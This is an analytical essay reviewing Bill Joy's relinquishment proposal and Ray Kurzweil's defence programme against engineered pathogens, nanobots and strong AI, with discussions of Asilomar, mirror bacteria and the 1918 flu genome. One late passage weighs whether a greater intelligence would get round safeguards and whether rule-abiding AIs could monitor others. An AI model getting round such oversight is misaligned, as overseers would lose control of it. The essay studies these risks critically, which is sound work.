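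The contrast with nuclear weapons is sound. In March 2000 a fifteen-year-old named Nate Ciccolo used information from the Internet to build a papier-mâché model of an atomic bomb for a school project, and it was accurate enough to prompt a visit from the FBI. He had no plutonium, so the model was harmless. The genome of a virus is closer to a finished weapon, because a laboratory can build the virus from it. But the laboratory work takes skill, much of which comes from practice. Joy half concedes this when he remarks that we are lucky Kaczynski was a mathematician and not a molecular biologist, since his profession would not have mattered if published knowledge were enough.

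Robotics has so far depended on the kind of large facility that Joy thought unnecessary, since the most capable AI systems come from companies whose data centres cost billions of dollars. But a finished system is easier to copy than to build, so his point may still apply to people who steal one.

Joy worries most about self-replication, because a pathogen or a replicator makes more of itself, whereas a bomb explodes only once. This is plainly true of pathogens, but for machines it is still conjecture. Joy cites the discovery of a small protein fragment that speeds up its own synthesis as a hint that self-replication may be more common, and harder to control, than people think. But that molecule works by joining two ready-made pieces that chemists have to supply, so it cannot spread beyond the flask. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* called the distance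 from such molecules to self-copying machines "a quantum leap".

John Seely Brown, then chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid, a research specialist at Berkeley, took the same objection further in *Don't Count Society Out* (2001). They argue that anything that copies itself depends on its surroundings, and that people have long limited copying by changing those surroundings, for instance through hand-washing and sanitary codes. They add that a virus that kills too efficiently destroys the hosts it needs. That limits natural viruses, but someone designing a weapon may not care whether the virus dies out afterwards, and a long incubation period could let it infect millions of people before the first deaths.

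Joy's last reason is that companies are developing GNR for profit and in competition with each other, whereas governments developed the older weapons, mostly in their own laboratories. He observes that nobody makes money by publicizing the dangers. His distinction between government and commercial research is too sharp, since he had worked for Darpa, the Pentagon's research agency, putting Berkeley Unix on the Internet, and governments paid for much of the work on the human genome.

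The risk of commercial losses can also discourage companies from pursuing dangerous technologies. Brown and Duguid cite StarLink, a genetically engineered maize that earned its maker less than $1 million in licences, while dealing with the crops it contaminated was costing the firm hundreds of millions. This risk would not deter a small group planning an attack, which has no money or reputation to lose.

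None of these reasons applies to the danger described in the passage that first alarmed Joy, that a society could gradually come to depend on its machines. This can happen without an attacker or a replicator, and a ban on dangerous capabilities would not prevent it.

### What Joy proposed to give up

Joy proposed relinquishment after rejecting two alternatives. Escaping into space would leave most people behind, and the dangers might follow those who left. Shields against the new technologies would not be ready in time, and the immune system that Drexler had proposed for the biosphere might attack the biosphere itself. Joy therefore wanted people to stop developing technologies that are too dangerous by limiting "our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge".

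Joy had rejected the alternatives as undesirable or unachievable, so he had to show that relinquishment was both desirable and achievable. His model was the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons, which it made because the weapons were hard to create but rogue states or terrorists could easily copy them afterwards. The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972. For GNR, Joy proposed inspections on an unprecedented scale, online and in laboratories, with new protection for intellectual property so that companies could open their work to inspectors. Scientists and engineers would adopt a code like the Hippocratic oath and report colleagues who broke it.

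This precedent is weaker than Joy suggests. The 1972 convention has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Diplomats spent years negotiating a system of inspections, and the United States rejected their draft in 2001. Joy asked for a verification regime "similar to that for biological weapons", but no such regime existed when he wrote. The treaty still did some good by making the weapons illegitimate and giving most governments a reason not to pursue them.

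Joy's other historical case went worse. In 1946 the United States proposed putting nuclear work under an international agency. The United Nations never adopted the plan, and three years later the Soviet Union exploded its own bomb. Joy admits this was the simpler problem, because inspectors could detect radioactivity and could more or less separate civilian from military work. He also says that verification is harder when forbidden work resembles legitimate work, and that GNR does not divide clearly into commercial and military uses, so by his own reasoning these technologies are among the hardest to police.

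Joy never listed what he wanted to prohibit, and many readers thought he meant whole fields. Kurzweil reported in 2005 that Joy called this a misinterpretation and wanted to limit only the most dangerous capabilities. Joy's examples were a ban on self-replicating nanotechnology and a voluntary agreement not to put the gene sequences of pathogens on the Internet. That year, he and Kurzweil argued in a newspaper against publishing one such sequence. Joy's wording in 2000 supports his account, since he wrote of "certain" kinds of knowledge. But he had also written that the new technologies were too powerful to shield against and that their different uses could not easily be separated. A reader who accepted both claims could reasonably conclude that a short list of bans would not be enough.

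In Wired's *Hope Is a Lousy Defense* (2003), Joy said that he had written a book of prescriptions but was holding it back because they did not satisfy him either. The Foresight Institute's *Bill Joy today* quoted his line from the interview about giving "the good guys a head start". Huang's *How much do we need to know?* (2006) reported that Joy still wanted to limit access to dangerous information, but that his venture-capital firm had also announced a $200 million fund for defences against pandemics and biological attack. Such a fund makes sense only if defences can arrive in time, which Joy had denied in 2000, so he had moved a good way toward Kurzweil's position.

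### Broad and fine-grained bans

Kurzweil accepted Joy's account of the dangers but rejected what he took to be Joy's remedy. He distinguished broad relinquishment, which means giving up a whole field such as nanotechnology, from fine-grained relinquishment, which means giving up one dangerous capability within a field. According to Kurzweil, he and Joy agreed that technology should advance and disagreed only about the "granularity" of what to give up.

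Kurzweil's first argument against broad bans is that no government could simply cancel nanotechnology, because it consists of many separate projects that all make things smaller. Stopping it would mean policing most of engineering, and he later argued that only a worldwide totalitarian state could attempt that. Even then, some work would continue underground, and terrorists and other "less responsible practitioners" would be the only ones with the expertise. Under a ban on biotechnology, people with cancer would also go without treatments it might have given them.

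The loss of treatments is a strong objection to banning genetic engineering but a weak one to banning research on a particular pathogen. Kurzweil's prediction that banned research would move underground is only partly convincing as an objection. The Soviet weapons programme shows that forbidden research can flourish in secret when a state pays for it. But Kurzweil also thinks that the prospect of profit drives these technologies, and a ban removes most of the profit, along with open suppliers and published results. Underground research would escape regulation, as he says, but it would probably also be slower.

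His objection to totalitarian enforcement is also a problem for his own alternative. He wants a ban on machines that can copy themselves in nature, regulatory oversight, and computer-assisted police surveillance. He mentions that intelligence agencies already scan telephone conversations for particular words, and he accepts that balancing privacy against protection will be hard. Enforcing a narrow ban would also require someone to inspect laboratories. This differs in degree from enforcing a broad ban, although having fewer laboratories to watch is a real advantage.

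Max More, a philosopher who wanted to use technology to overcome human limits, was much harsher. In the Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), he scolded Joy for failing to do the reading, though he himself mistakenly named Moravec instead of Searle as the man who was talking to Kurzweil. More considered relinquishment unworkable because six billion people would never all agree to give up such large benefits. He pointed out that people had not managed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, even though these are terrifying and relatively easy to detect. He also argued that if only responsible people gave up the technologies, they would be disarming themselves.

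More also thought relinquishment unethical, and he likened Joy's reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite stake overwhelms every other consideration. The comparison is easier to judge as an inequality. Leaving other costs aside, a ban is worth having if

Δp × L > C,

where Δp is the amount by which the ban lowers the probability of catastrophe, L is the loss in a catastrophe, and C is the value of the benefits people give up. Joy stresses L, which is enormous. More replies that C is large too, because billions of people are ill or hungry, and that Δp is close to zero for an attempted global ban and negative for a partial one. If he is right that Δp is negative, a larger L only makes the ban worse. The dispute therefore turns mainly on Δp.

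The same inequality explains why even More leaves some room for voluntary, fine-grained limits. When a safer path to the same benefits exists, C is small, so even a slight reduction in risk justifies the ban.

One part of More's essay does support the charge of neglect. He declines to discuss genetic engineering because he considers it "an insignificant danger" compared with nanotechnology and runaway AI. Yet genetic engineering was the most developed of Joy's three technologies, and Kurzweil expected engineered pathogens to arrive before dangerous nanomachines.

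More adds that relinquishment might not be the most ethical choice even if it improved the odds of survival, because he also values the unrestricted search for knowledge. But extinction would end that search for everyone. He calls ageing and death a "serial extinction", but others can carry on the search when individuals die.

Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at MIT, doubted that anyone could choose which research to give up. Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy* quotes him as saying that people cannot tell even now whether cars have been good for society on balance. This is a fair objection to judging a whole field in advance, but it is weaker against a ban on one capability, such as self-replication in the wild, when most of the field's benefits do not depend on that capability.

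### Social responses to a warning

Brown and Duguid (2000), in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, object to Joy's forecast more than to his remedy. They accuse him of tunnel vision because he looks at technologies alone and misses the laws, protests and markets that redirect them. Their main parallel is nuclear power. In the 1950s, enthusiasts expected a reactor in every home, and pessimists expected an apocalypse. As late as 1974, experts predicted about 4,000 nuclear plants in the United States by the end of the century, but the country ended up with around 100. Regulators, environmental campaigners and worried neighbours helped to slow construction.

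The example of nuclear power is good evidence that technologies do not advance automatically, but it is less reassuring about safety. Part of the opposition came after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl, and people can learn from an accident only if they survive it. Brown and Duguid also point to farmers' and shoppers' resistance to genetically modified food. Companies are vulnerable to such resistance because they need customers, unlike someone making a pathogen in secret.

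In their 2000 article, Brown and Duguid credit earlier prophets of doom, such as Malthus and H. G. Wells, with moving society to act and so helping to prevent what they foretold. In a longer reply a year later, they tell the story of Malthus differently. He had calculated that by 2000 the population would be 256 times larger and food production only nine times larger. In fact the population grew about sixfold and farming kept up, while families in industrial cities had less need of many children. Brown and Duguid do not attribute any of this to his warning, but they say it provided a rationale for the repressive Poor Laws of the nineteenth century. They also fear that exaggerating the new dangers could lead to a loss of civil liberties. Their later version is more convincing, and it means that nobody can count on a warning to bring about a remedy.

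Their predictions about machines have aged badly, and evidently show the tunnel vision they criticized. They wrote that computer science was almost as far as ever from matching the linguistic competence of a five-year-old, which is no longer true. They also cited a conference at which robotics experts rated the possibility of robots displacing humans at zero on a scale from zero to five.

### Asilomar and mirror bacteria

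Biologists have twice tried something close to fine-grained relinquishment. In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter in *Science* asking scientists worldwide to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. The committee worried that common bacteria might acquire new toxins, resistance to antibiotics or genes from tumour viruses. Researchers seem to have complied. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work with precautions matched to the risk, such as using weakened bacteria unlikely to survive outside the laboratory. A few of the most dangerous experiments remained off limits. The American government issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them over the following years, as the feared accidents did not happen.

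Asilomar shows that scientists can agree to stop research, and patients still received the benefits of the field. By the early 1980s people with diabetes could use insulin from engineered bacteria. But the conditions were favourable. Few laboratories could do the experiments, and Genentech, the company that led the commercial use of the technique, was not founded until 1976. The pause lasted only seven months, so scientists gave up very little. The meeting also dealt with accidents and set aside biological weapons, at a time when the Soviet Union was expanding its secret programme to develop them.

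The campaign against mirror bacteria goes further, because it has no planned end. Many molecules in living things are left- or right-handed, like gloves. Natural proteins are made almost entirely of left-handed amino acids, and the sugars in DNA are right-handed. A mirror bacterium would reverse them all. In December 2024 Katarzyna Adamala and 37 colleagues warned in *Confronting risks of mirror life*, also published in *Science*, that immune systems might fail to recognize such a bacterium, and that most of the viruses and predators that control ordinary bacteria could not attack it. It might then infect people, animals and plants. Much of the food in nature would have the wrong handedness for it to use, but nutrients with no handedness might be enough to sustain it.

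Adamala and her colleagues thought that building a mirror cell was at least a decade away. They recommended that nobody try unless compelling evidence showed that it would be safe, and that funders refuse to support the work. Adamala had been working toward a mirror cell herself and gave it up.

This is a narrow ban of the kind Kurzweil favours. It does not cover individual mirror proteins, which chemists can already make and which may be useful as drugs because the body breaks them down slowly. His objection about underground work only partly applies. A mirror cell would take specialized laboratories years to build, so a secret group without money or collaborators would not get far quickly, although a state might. Unlike calls to slow AI, the ban threatens no existing business, because nobody sells mirror bacteria.

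By 2026 nobody had announced a mirror bacterium, and the restraint still depended mainly on voluntary decisions by scientists and funders. It had not yet been seriously tested, because nobody knew how to build the organism. Scientists who accept the ban still disagree about how close to a mirror cell research may come. A mirror ribosome, which would assemble mirror proteins, could make useful drugs much easier to produce, but it would also be a major component of a mirror cell. An inspector who found one in a laboratory could not tell from the ribosome alone whether its owners intended to make drugs or a mirror cell.

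## Ray Kurzweil's defence programme in The Singularity Is Near

Kurzweil bases his answer to Joy on defences in chapter 8 of his 2005 book (pp. 391–426). Joy had rejected them in 2000 because he thought they would come too late.

In the chapter's opening pages, Kurzweil admits that he deliberately left a danger out of *The Age of Intelligent Machines*. While writing the book in the mid-1980s, he worried that anyone trained in genetic engineering could use fairly common equipment to turn a bacterium or virus into a new disease. He did not want to give "the wrong people any destructive ideas", or to hear on the radio one day that the people behind a disaster had got their ideas from him. Critics complained that the book stressed the benefits of technology and ignored its pitfalls, and he calls that criticism "reasonable". He discussed the dangers in *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which he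 wrote in 1997 and 1998, after films such as *Outbreak* had made new viruses a popular fear.

By his own account, Kurzweil knew of a danger and left it out, which is neglect. His reason deserves some respect, since certain information helps attackers more than defenders. But he could have warned readers about engineered disease without explaining how to create it, as Drexler did in 1986 when he mentioned programmable germs. Soviet scientists did not need the idea from him, because they were already working on such weapons. His silence mainly affected ordinary readers, who might have pressed their governments for defences sooner. By 2005 he had dropped most of this caution. He still refused to print web addresses for bomb designs, but he described a two-phase nanobot attack, including how many minutes it would take.

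### Each defence brings the next danger

Kurzweil counts engineered viruses, self-copying nanobots and strong AI among the existential risks, Bostrom's term for dangers that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. In the section that begins on page 400, he predicts that nanobots will end the danger from engineered viruses by making antiviral treatment "fully effective" in the 2020s. Self-copying nanobots will be a greater danger because they will be far stronger and faster than any microbe. Strong AI will eventually end that danger, but unfriendly AI will then present "an even more compelling existential risk", and Kurzweil names no later technology that could deal with it.

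In a talk the following year, Kurzweil (2006) explained the principle behind the sequence, which is that a solution has to be more intelligent than the threat it meets. By this principle, nanobots can defend against viruses and AI can defend against nanobots, but people have no defence against an AI more intelligent than they are. The principle is doubtful as a general rule. Quarantine and face masks are not intelligent, yet Kurzweil partly credits them with containing SARS, a new and deadly respiratory virus, in 2003.

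The sequence also depends on timing. If an attack becomes possible in year A and the defence works from year D, people are exposed for D − A years. Kurzweil thinks that ordinary college laboratories have had the means to make extremely dangerous pathogens since the 1980s. If nanobots end that danger only in the 2020s, the exposure lasts about forty years. With a constant probability p of a catastrophic attack each year, the chance of getting through is

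(1 − p)^40.

This is 96 per cent if p is one in a thousand, but only 67 per cent if p is one in a hundred.

Kurzweil does not estimate the probability p, although he quotes estimates for nuclear war. President Kennedy reportedly put the chance of all-out war during the Cuban missile crisis between 33 and 50 per cent, and the mathematician John von Neumann thought nuclear Armageddon close to certain. Kurzweil is somewhat encouraged that all-out nuclear war has not happened. But people usually survive a one-in-three risk, and surviving it does not show that the risk was smaller.

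The nanobots that end the danger from viruses belong to the same technology that creates the danger from nanobots, so once they exist, strong AI must arrive soon. It must also be friendly before anyone can trust it to protect the planet. The problem of making AI safe must therefore be solved before the danger from nanobots can end, even though Kurzweil places it at the end of the sequence.

Kurzweil recognises that this defence depends on AI being on people's side. In the imaginary conversation that ends the chapter, his character says that AI will protect people from malevolent nanotechnology. Ned Ludd, the legendary machine-breaker, replies, "Assuming it's on our side," and Kurzweil's character agrees.

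Kurzweil is less careful about how far ahead the defenders need to be. He wants defensive technology to stay at least one step ahead of destructive technology, or at worst "a quick step behind". Being a step behind might be good enough against a slow epidemic, but it would not be against the nanobot attack he describes, whose second phase lasts about ninety minutes.

### The nanotechnology immune system

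To cover the period before strong AI, Kurzweil proposes a nanotechnology immune system. Nanobot sentinels would be spread throughout the environment and human bodies to detect rogue replicators. If they found any, defensive nanobots would appear in large numbers and destroy the replicators. He expects the system to develop piece by piece, as antivirus software did. In 2005 he thought it was too early to design one because nobody knew exactly what it would have to defend against.

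Kurzweil and Freitas disagreed about whether the defenders must be able to copy themselves. Freitas proposed factories, set up in advance, that could turn out defenders with no such ability. Kurzweil thinks this would work at first, but that a fixed force would lose once the attackers outnumbered it by enough. Suppose that N attackers each make one copy per cycle, and that each of D defenders can destroy m attackers per cycle. The defenders can hold the attackers back only if

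mD ≥ N.

Freitas's defenders can win if the sentinels detect the attack while there are still few attacking replicators. Extra defenders add little time if detection is late, because a force a thousand times larger offsets only about ten doublings, or 17 minutes if each copy takes 100 seconds. Early detection therefore matters at least as much as whether the defenders can copy themselves.

Kurzweil is too optimistic about detection. He says that a single foreign protein triggers rapid action in the human body, and that the immune system is responding strongly by the time a pathogen nears a critical level. But the body usually needs a week or more to produce many antibodies against a virus that is new to it, and people sometimes die in the meantime. A nanobot defence would have to find the attackers during their quiet first phase.

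Charles Darwin, another character in the closing conversation, raises the most serious objection. He points out that defensive nanobots spread across the planet would look just like the first phase of the attack. A hacker might alter their software to make them copy themselves endlessly. Kurzweil's character replies, "we'll have to be careful about that, won't we?" When pressed, he admits that a software virus could turn the system into a destroyer and concludes that software security will be the decisive issue.

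Kurzweil thinks people should build a nanotechnology immune system even though it might attack what it is meant to protect. The human immune system sometimes attacks the body, he argues, but nobody would choose to live without one. Kurzweil (2006) gave the same answer to Joy, who had raised the danger of such "autoimmune" attacks.

The comparison with autoimmune disease does not really answer the hacking objection, because an autoimmune disease harms one person and does not spread. A planetary defence running the same software everywhere could fail everywhere at once, and a hacker would not have to spend weeks distributing nanobots because the defenders would already be in place. Freitas's design looks better on this point, since a hacker could misuse his factories but could not make the defenders multiply by themselves. Kurzweil at least prints the objection in a strong form and does not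 claim to have solved it.

### Computer viruses as evidence

Kurzweil's main evidence that defences can keep up is the history of computer viruses. In *Testimony of Ray Kurzweil on the Societal Implications of Nanotechnology*, Kurzweil (2003) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that people had once feared viruses would destroy the networks they infected. Instead, defences had kept them at "a nuisance level", and the software industry had achieved this without regulation. He repeated the argument in his book. He answers the objection that computer viruses rarely kill by saying that this strengthens his case, because most virus writers would not release a lethal one and society would respond much more seriously if they did.

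That reply works for vandals but not for people who want to kill. The record since 2005 is also less comforting. In May 2017 the self-spreading program WannaCry disrupted about a third of the hospital trusts in England. Microsoft had issued a fix two months earlier, but many organizations had not installed it. An attack can therefore succeed even when defenders develop a remedy first.

Biological defence is harder still. A software company can send a fix to millions of machines within hours, and owners can restore lost files from a backup. A vaccine has to be tested, manufactured and then injected into each person. Kurzweil blames regulation for the difference, but much of the delay would remain without it.

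His other encouraging example is the response to SARS. He says researchers sequenced the virus within 31 days of the outbreak, compared with fifteen years for HIV. The HIV figure is wrong, since French researchers isolated that virus in 1983 and scientists published its full sequence in January 1985. Sequencing had become much faster by 2003, but not by as much as Kurzweil claims.

### What the programme contains

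Kurzweil's most urgent recommendation, in a list that begins on page 422, is for the United States to spend tens of billions of dollars a year on defensive technologies. He correctly puts this at less than 1 per cent of the country's economic output. He wants most of the money to go first to antiviral drugs that work against many viruses, since researchers will not have time to design a separate drug for each new one. He had particular hopes for RNA interference, a way of blocking the genetic messages that a virus needs to multiply.

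He also wants faster approval of new treatments. He observes that bioterrorists do not have to submit anything to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but the scientists trying to stop them do. This is a good point, but he weakens it with the exaggerated claim that each year's delay in heart disease treatments causes a million American deaths. Heart disease killed about 650,000 Americans in 2004, so even a perfect cure could not have saved a million in a year.

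Kurzweil was also out of date on one detail. He reported discussions about letting companies use animals to test defences against biological attack where human trials would be unethical. The FDA had already adopted a rule allowing this in 2002.

Kurzweil's proposal for early warning is more persuasive. A worldwide programme would confidentially test random blood samples for unknown or changing pathogens. Public health authorities had suggested this for years without getting enough money. The programme would easily justify its cost if it revealed an engineered virus with a long incubation period before many people fell ill.

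For nanotechnology, Kurzweil relies mainly on the safety guidelines and on a future immune system. He accepts that biologists may sometimes need short, targeted moratoriums, but thinks nanotechnologists are unlikely to. This is odd, because he considers self-copying nanobots more dangerous than viruses. He may think the guidelines make a moratorium unnecessary, but he also says a determined opponent could defeat the safeguards they recommend. In 2003 he suggested that nanotechnology programmes spend 3 to 5 per cent of their budgets on ethical, legal and social questions, as the Human Genome Project had done.

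Kurzweil also wants a stronger World Health Organization and more public awareness of the dangers, though he worries that frightened voters might demand broad bans. He thinks pre-emptive action is needed against terrorists with weapons of mass destruction and against states that support them, and that police and intelligence agencies should use the most powerful technology available. He asks how these agencies could break up a network of suicide terrorists if they had to wait for each member to commit a crime. But he adds that tyrants have used the same reasoning and that no technology will remove the dilemma.

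Kurzweil's support for surveillance conflicts with his concern for software security. He is willing to consider "trapdoors" that would let the authorities read encrypted messages if courts and legislators supervise their use. He also expects that governments will sometimes need access to software running inside people's bodies. But anyone who finds or steals the key to a trapdoor can use it too. In 2024 American investigators found that hackers linked to China had broken into telephone companies and copied information that law-enforcement agencies had requested under court orders.

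The programme is fairly detailed on genetics and much thinner on nanotechnology. Apart from the overall budget, Kurzweil gives few costs and rarely says who would do the work or by when, so it is hard to judge whether any particular defence would be ready in time. His broader theory does not make this easier to judge. In chapter 9 he says that regulation has had little measurable effect on the growth of technology, but in chapter 8 he complains that it delays vital medicines by years. Both statements may be true, but if so, a smooth general trend is little help in predicting when a particular medicine will be available.

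### How the forecasts stand in 2026

Several of Kurzweil's recommendations depend on dates, and enough time has passed to check many of them.

| Forecast in 2005 | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Dust-sized devices able to carry out reconnaissance before 2010 | Wrong, on the public record |
| People need to start deploying defences against nanotechnology in the late 2010s | Wrong |
| Technology able to protect the Earth from asteroids within ten to twenty years or so | Partly right |
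| Software running in people's bodies and brains in the 2020s | Right for a minority of people with medical implants |
| Nanobots end the danger from engineered viruses in the 2020s | Very unlikely, with just over three years left |
| A nanotechnology immune system becomes a great political issue of the 2020s and 2030s | No sign of it so far |
| AI matches the full range of human intelligence by about 2030 | Still open |

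The forecast about dust-sized devices was far off. In 2013 British soldiers in Afghanistan were using a reconnaissance helicopter about ten centimetres long, which was very small for the time. The forecast about asteroids was more accurate. In 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into an asteroid about 160 metres wide and shortened its orbit around a larger companion by about half an hour. This showed that the method works, but nobody has a system ready to stop a large asteroid at short notice.

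Kurzweil was right that software in the body would create security problems. In 2017, about 465,000 American pacemakers needed a software update because a nearby hacker could have changed their settings. RNA interference also led to useful medicines, but the first, which regulators approved in 2018, treats an inherited nerve disease rather than a virus.

Kurzweil's nanotechnology forecasts failed because he based them on the rate of miniaturization. In 2003 he told Congress that technology was shrinking by a factor of 5.6 per decade in each dimension, and that most technology would be nanotechnology by the 2020s. In his 2005 book he gave a factor of about four. Over twenty years, a device would become 31 times smaller at the first rate and 16 times smaller at the second, but he still expected nanobots in the 2020s. Neither rate can be used to predict when anyone will learn to build a machine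 that can move about, find materials and copy itself. Chipmakers have produced extremely small parts without getting much closer to building such a machine.

His forecast for AI has held up much better. On the book's website, Kurzweil predicted that machines would match the range and subtlety of human intelligence "within a quarter century", and by 2026 many people in the field thought this possible. But this success makes his defence sequence look worse, because he expected nanobots to be protecting people from viruses before strong AI arrived. AI has instead advanced rapidly while nobody has built a nanobot. Nobody has yet had to defend against nanobots, but strong AI, the danger he ranked highest, may arrive while people are still exposed to engineered viruses.

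### Bill Hibbard's criticism

Within weeks of the book's publication, the AI researcher Bill Hibbard wrote in *Review of The Singularity is Near by Ray Kurzweil* (2005) that it was a good book but failed to deal adequately with the dangers of AI. Kurzweil had described the threats from genetics and nanotechnology in detail, along with possible defences. Hibbard found it puzzling that the section on dangers, which he cited as pages 397 to 400, had scenarios for both of these but none for AI.

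Hibbard is right about those pages, which cover engineered pathogens, gray goo and several variations on it, but no hostile AI. But Kurzweil calls AI the more compelling risk in the very next section, and in the section that begins on page 408 he asks whether robots more intelligent than people would remain friendly to them. Hibbard mentions neither passage. Kurzweil did not overlook the danger, but he never explained how it might unfold. He describes a nanobot attack in detail, including the raw material, the number of doublings and the time each phase would take, but says little more about a hostile AI than that it would be too clever to control.

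On page 420 Kurzweil says that nothing can give absolute protection against strong AI. He trusts an open free market, where customers must accept each small advance. He expects AI to become part of people's bodies and brains, so that "it will reflect our values because it will be us." On page 424 he recommends that society encourage liberty, tolerance and respect for knowledge and diversity, in the hope that future machines will share these values. "If this sounds vague, it is," he writes. He then adds that people do not seem to agree on what human values should be, which makes the plan even less specific.

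Hibbard asked whom Kurzweil meant by "us". He thought that the wealthy and powerful would get AI first and that everyone else would get it later, "if they allow it". He feared that without regulation, the gap in intelligence among humans would grow larger than the gap between people and their pets. Kurzweil answers worries about inequality by arguing that new technologies soon become almost free. This may not be enough if AI can improve itself quickly, because even a short lead could then become permanent. Making AI cheap also would not stop a machine that was pursuing its own goals.

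Hibbard also rejected Kurzweil's reliance on markets. He argued that nobody would have preferred an open market in nuclear weapons to the secret government programmes that controlled them. He pointed out that Kurzweil and Joy had just argued in *The New York Times* against publishing the genome of the 1918 influenza virus. Hibbard called this a preference for secret government programmes, which overstates their position, because a genome can be withheld from publication without such a programme. But Kurzweil did support restricting information about a virus while opposing government control of AI, even though he considered AI more dangerous.

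Kurzweil's own chapter contains a better argument against relying on the market. In the section on existential risks, he says that people cannot deal with such dangers by trial and error, but market acceptance is a form of trial and error. Customers try a product and stop buying it if it goes wrong, which works when they can see the fault and survive it. Kurzweil also cites a warning from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who researched how to keep self-improving AI friendly, that nobody can recall such a system and that its designers must get it right the first time. In Kurzweil's favour, releasing weak systems gradually may expose some faults while people can still correct them.

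The two men also disagreed about technical safeguards. Kurzweil thought none could work, because a greater intelligence will always get round measures devised by a lesser one. Hibbard replied that engineers should design the greater intelligence so that it has no motive to get round them. AIs that obeyed the rules could then help find and eliminate those that did not. This is a good reply, because the AIs enforcing the rules could be as intelligent as those they monitored. But someone would first have to build a trustworthy enforcer and prevent hackers from corrupting it, so Hibbard's plan depends on solving much of the original problem. He argued that this was a reason to start work, as Kurzweil had argued about defences against engineered viruses and nanobots, which he also considered difficult and necessary.

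Kurzweil kept the same approach to AI over the next few years. In his 2006 talk he admitted that relying on good values was not foolproof but said it was the best anyone could do. The New Atlantis (2009) reported that he gave much the same advice at a conference on the Singularity three years later. The magazine's unsympathetic reporter complained that most of the talk came straight out of the book.

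### How much room the dangers get

Chapter 8 makes up about 7 per cent of the book. About eleven of its pages describe the dangers, and about thirteen deal with defences. The rest covers the benefits of technology, the history of the debate and the case against relinquishment. By comparison, Kurzweil spends about 27 pages on the future of intelligence in the universe and 58 on replies to his critics.

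Judged by his own ranking of the dangers, Kurzweil gave AI too little room in the chapter. The three main passages on the danger from AI, in the sections that begin on pages 408, 416 and 422, total fewer than 600 words out of roughly 15,000. He gives about 500 words to the possibility that the world is a computer simulation whose operators might switch it off, though he says this is "not high on my worry list". That is twice the length of the passage on page 420 about protection from unfriendly AI.

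The chapter also has little effect on the book's other forecasts. Kurzweil asks whether catastrophes might interrupt the acceleration of technology, and answers that progress has continued smoothly through asteroid impacts and major wars. Only survivors can look back on such a record, so it gives little reason to leave his forecast dates unchanged. The record behind Garreau's Prevail scenario has the same weakness.

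## Engineered pathogens in futurist forecasts

Kurzweil ranks engineered viruses as the nearest danger because an attacker could make one with existing technology, whereas nobody has yet built a nanobot. Viruses already copy themselves and spread from host to host, and many laboratories have the equipment to alter them.

The astronomer Martin Rees is not a Singularity advocate, but he reasons in much the same way. In *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker*, an article he wrote with the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, Rees (2021), like Joy, contrasts nuclear weapons with biotechnology, whose tools are small-scale and also have peaceful uses. Hundreds of laboratories study dangerous pathogens. The cost of reading a human genome has fallen from billions of dollars to less than $1,000. In 2018 a Canadian team reported that it had rebuilt horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, which implied that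 somebody could rebuild smallpox too.

The low price of reading DNA is weaker evidence of danger than it seems, because reading a genome does not produce a virus, and cheap reading helps doctors identify a new disease. The synthesis of horsepox virus is better evidence. Mirror bacteria are probably much further off than some other biological dangers. The nearest danger is not necessarily the most probable. States and a few private groups have had dangerous pathogens for decades and have seldom used them, so a forecaster has to estimate both how many people could cause a catastrophe and how often one of them would try.

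### The 1918 influenza genome

In October 2005 American scientists completed the genome sequence of the influenza virus that killed about 50 million people in 1918 and 1919, and rebuilt the virus. The US government put the full sequence in GenBank, a public database. KurzweilAI's *Ray Kurzweil calls for 1918 flu genome to be ‘un-published’* (2005) records that Kurzweil demanded the sequence's removal on 9 October, two days after the journal *Science* published the work. On 17 October he and Joy published the argument in *The New York Times* under the title "Recipe for Destruction".

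They called the genome "essentially the design of a weapon of mass destruction" (quoted in Boing Boing, 2005). They thought it more dangerous than the design of an atomic bomb, partly because an attacker would need no rare materials, as Joy had argued in 2000, and partly because a contagious virus could kill many more people than a bomb dropped on a city.

In an extract circulated on the Politech mailing list, Kurzweil and Joy suggested that scientists could publish particular findings, such as a mutation that might explain the virus's severity, but share the complete genome only with colleagues who gave security assurances. They wanted international agreements to limit such publications. The Foresight Institute reported that they also called for a "new Manhattan Project" to develop defences against viruses.

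A federal advisory board on biosecurity reviewed the research on the 1918 virus beforehand and unanimously favoured publishing it. The biologist Phillip Sharp argued in *Science* that nobody can predict which researcher will use a result to find a treatment, so restricting access to approved readers would lose some of the benefit. Publication would also let scientists monitoring bird flu compare new strains with the 1918 virus and look for the same warning signs. Much of the genome was already public, because the researchers had been publishing the virus's genes one at a time for years, and by 2005 only three of its eight gene segments were new. According to the blog post *Avian flu and 1918* (2005), *Science* had made release of the genome a condition of publication. That would fit the usual scientific rule that others must be able to check a result.

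*Ray Kurzweil* (2005), a scornful post on another blog, makes two objections. The first is that designs for atomic bombs are already easy to find, which misses the point that building a bomb also requires rare materials. The second, that pandemic influenza makes a poor weapon, is better. Nobody can aim the virus, and it would soon reach the attacker's own country. As with gray goo, though, that deters governments more than people who want to kill everyone.

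The genome stayed in GenBank, but later that month the US government added the rebuilt virus to its list of agents that laboratories must register to hold. By late 2026 no attacker appeared to have used the genome or the virus. In 2009 another influenza virus of the same subtype caused a pandemic, and experiments on mice the next year indicated that the vaccine against it also protected against the 1918 virus. Publication therefore looks like the right decision in this case, but the reassurance about immunity would not apply to a pathogen to which people had never been exposed.

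A published genome also cannot be withdrawn, and the number of people able to use it keeps growing. A sequence that only a few dozen laboratories could exploit in one decade may be usable by thousands in the next. Kurzweil and Joy admitted that their request came rather late.

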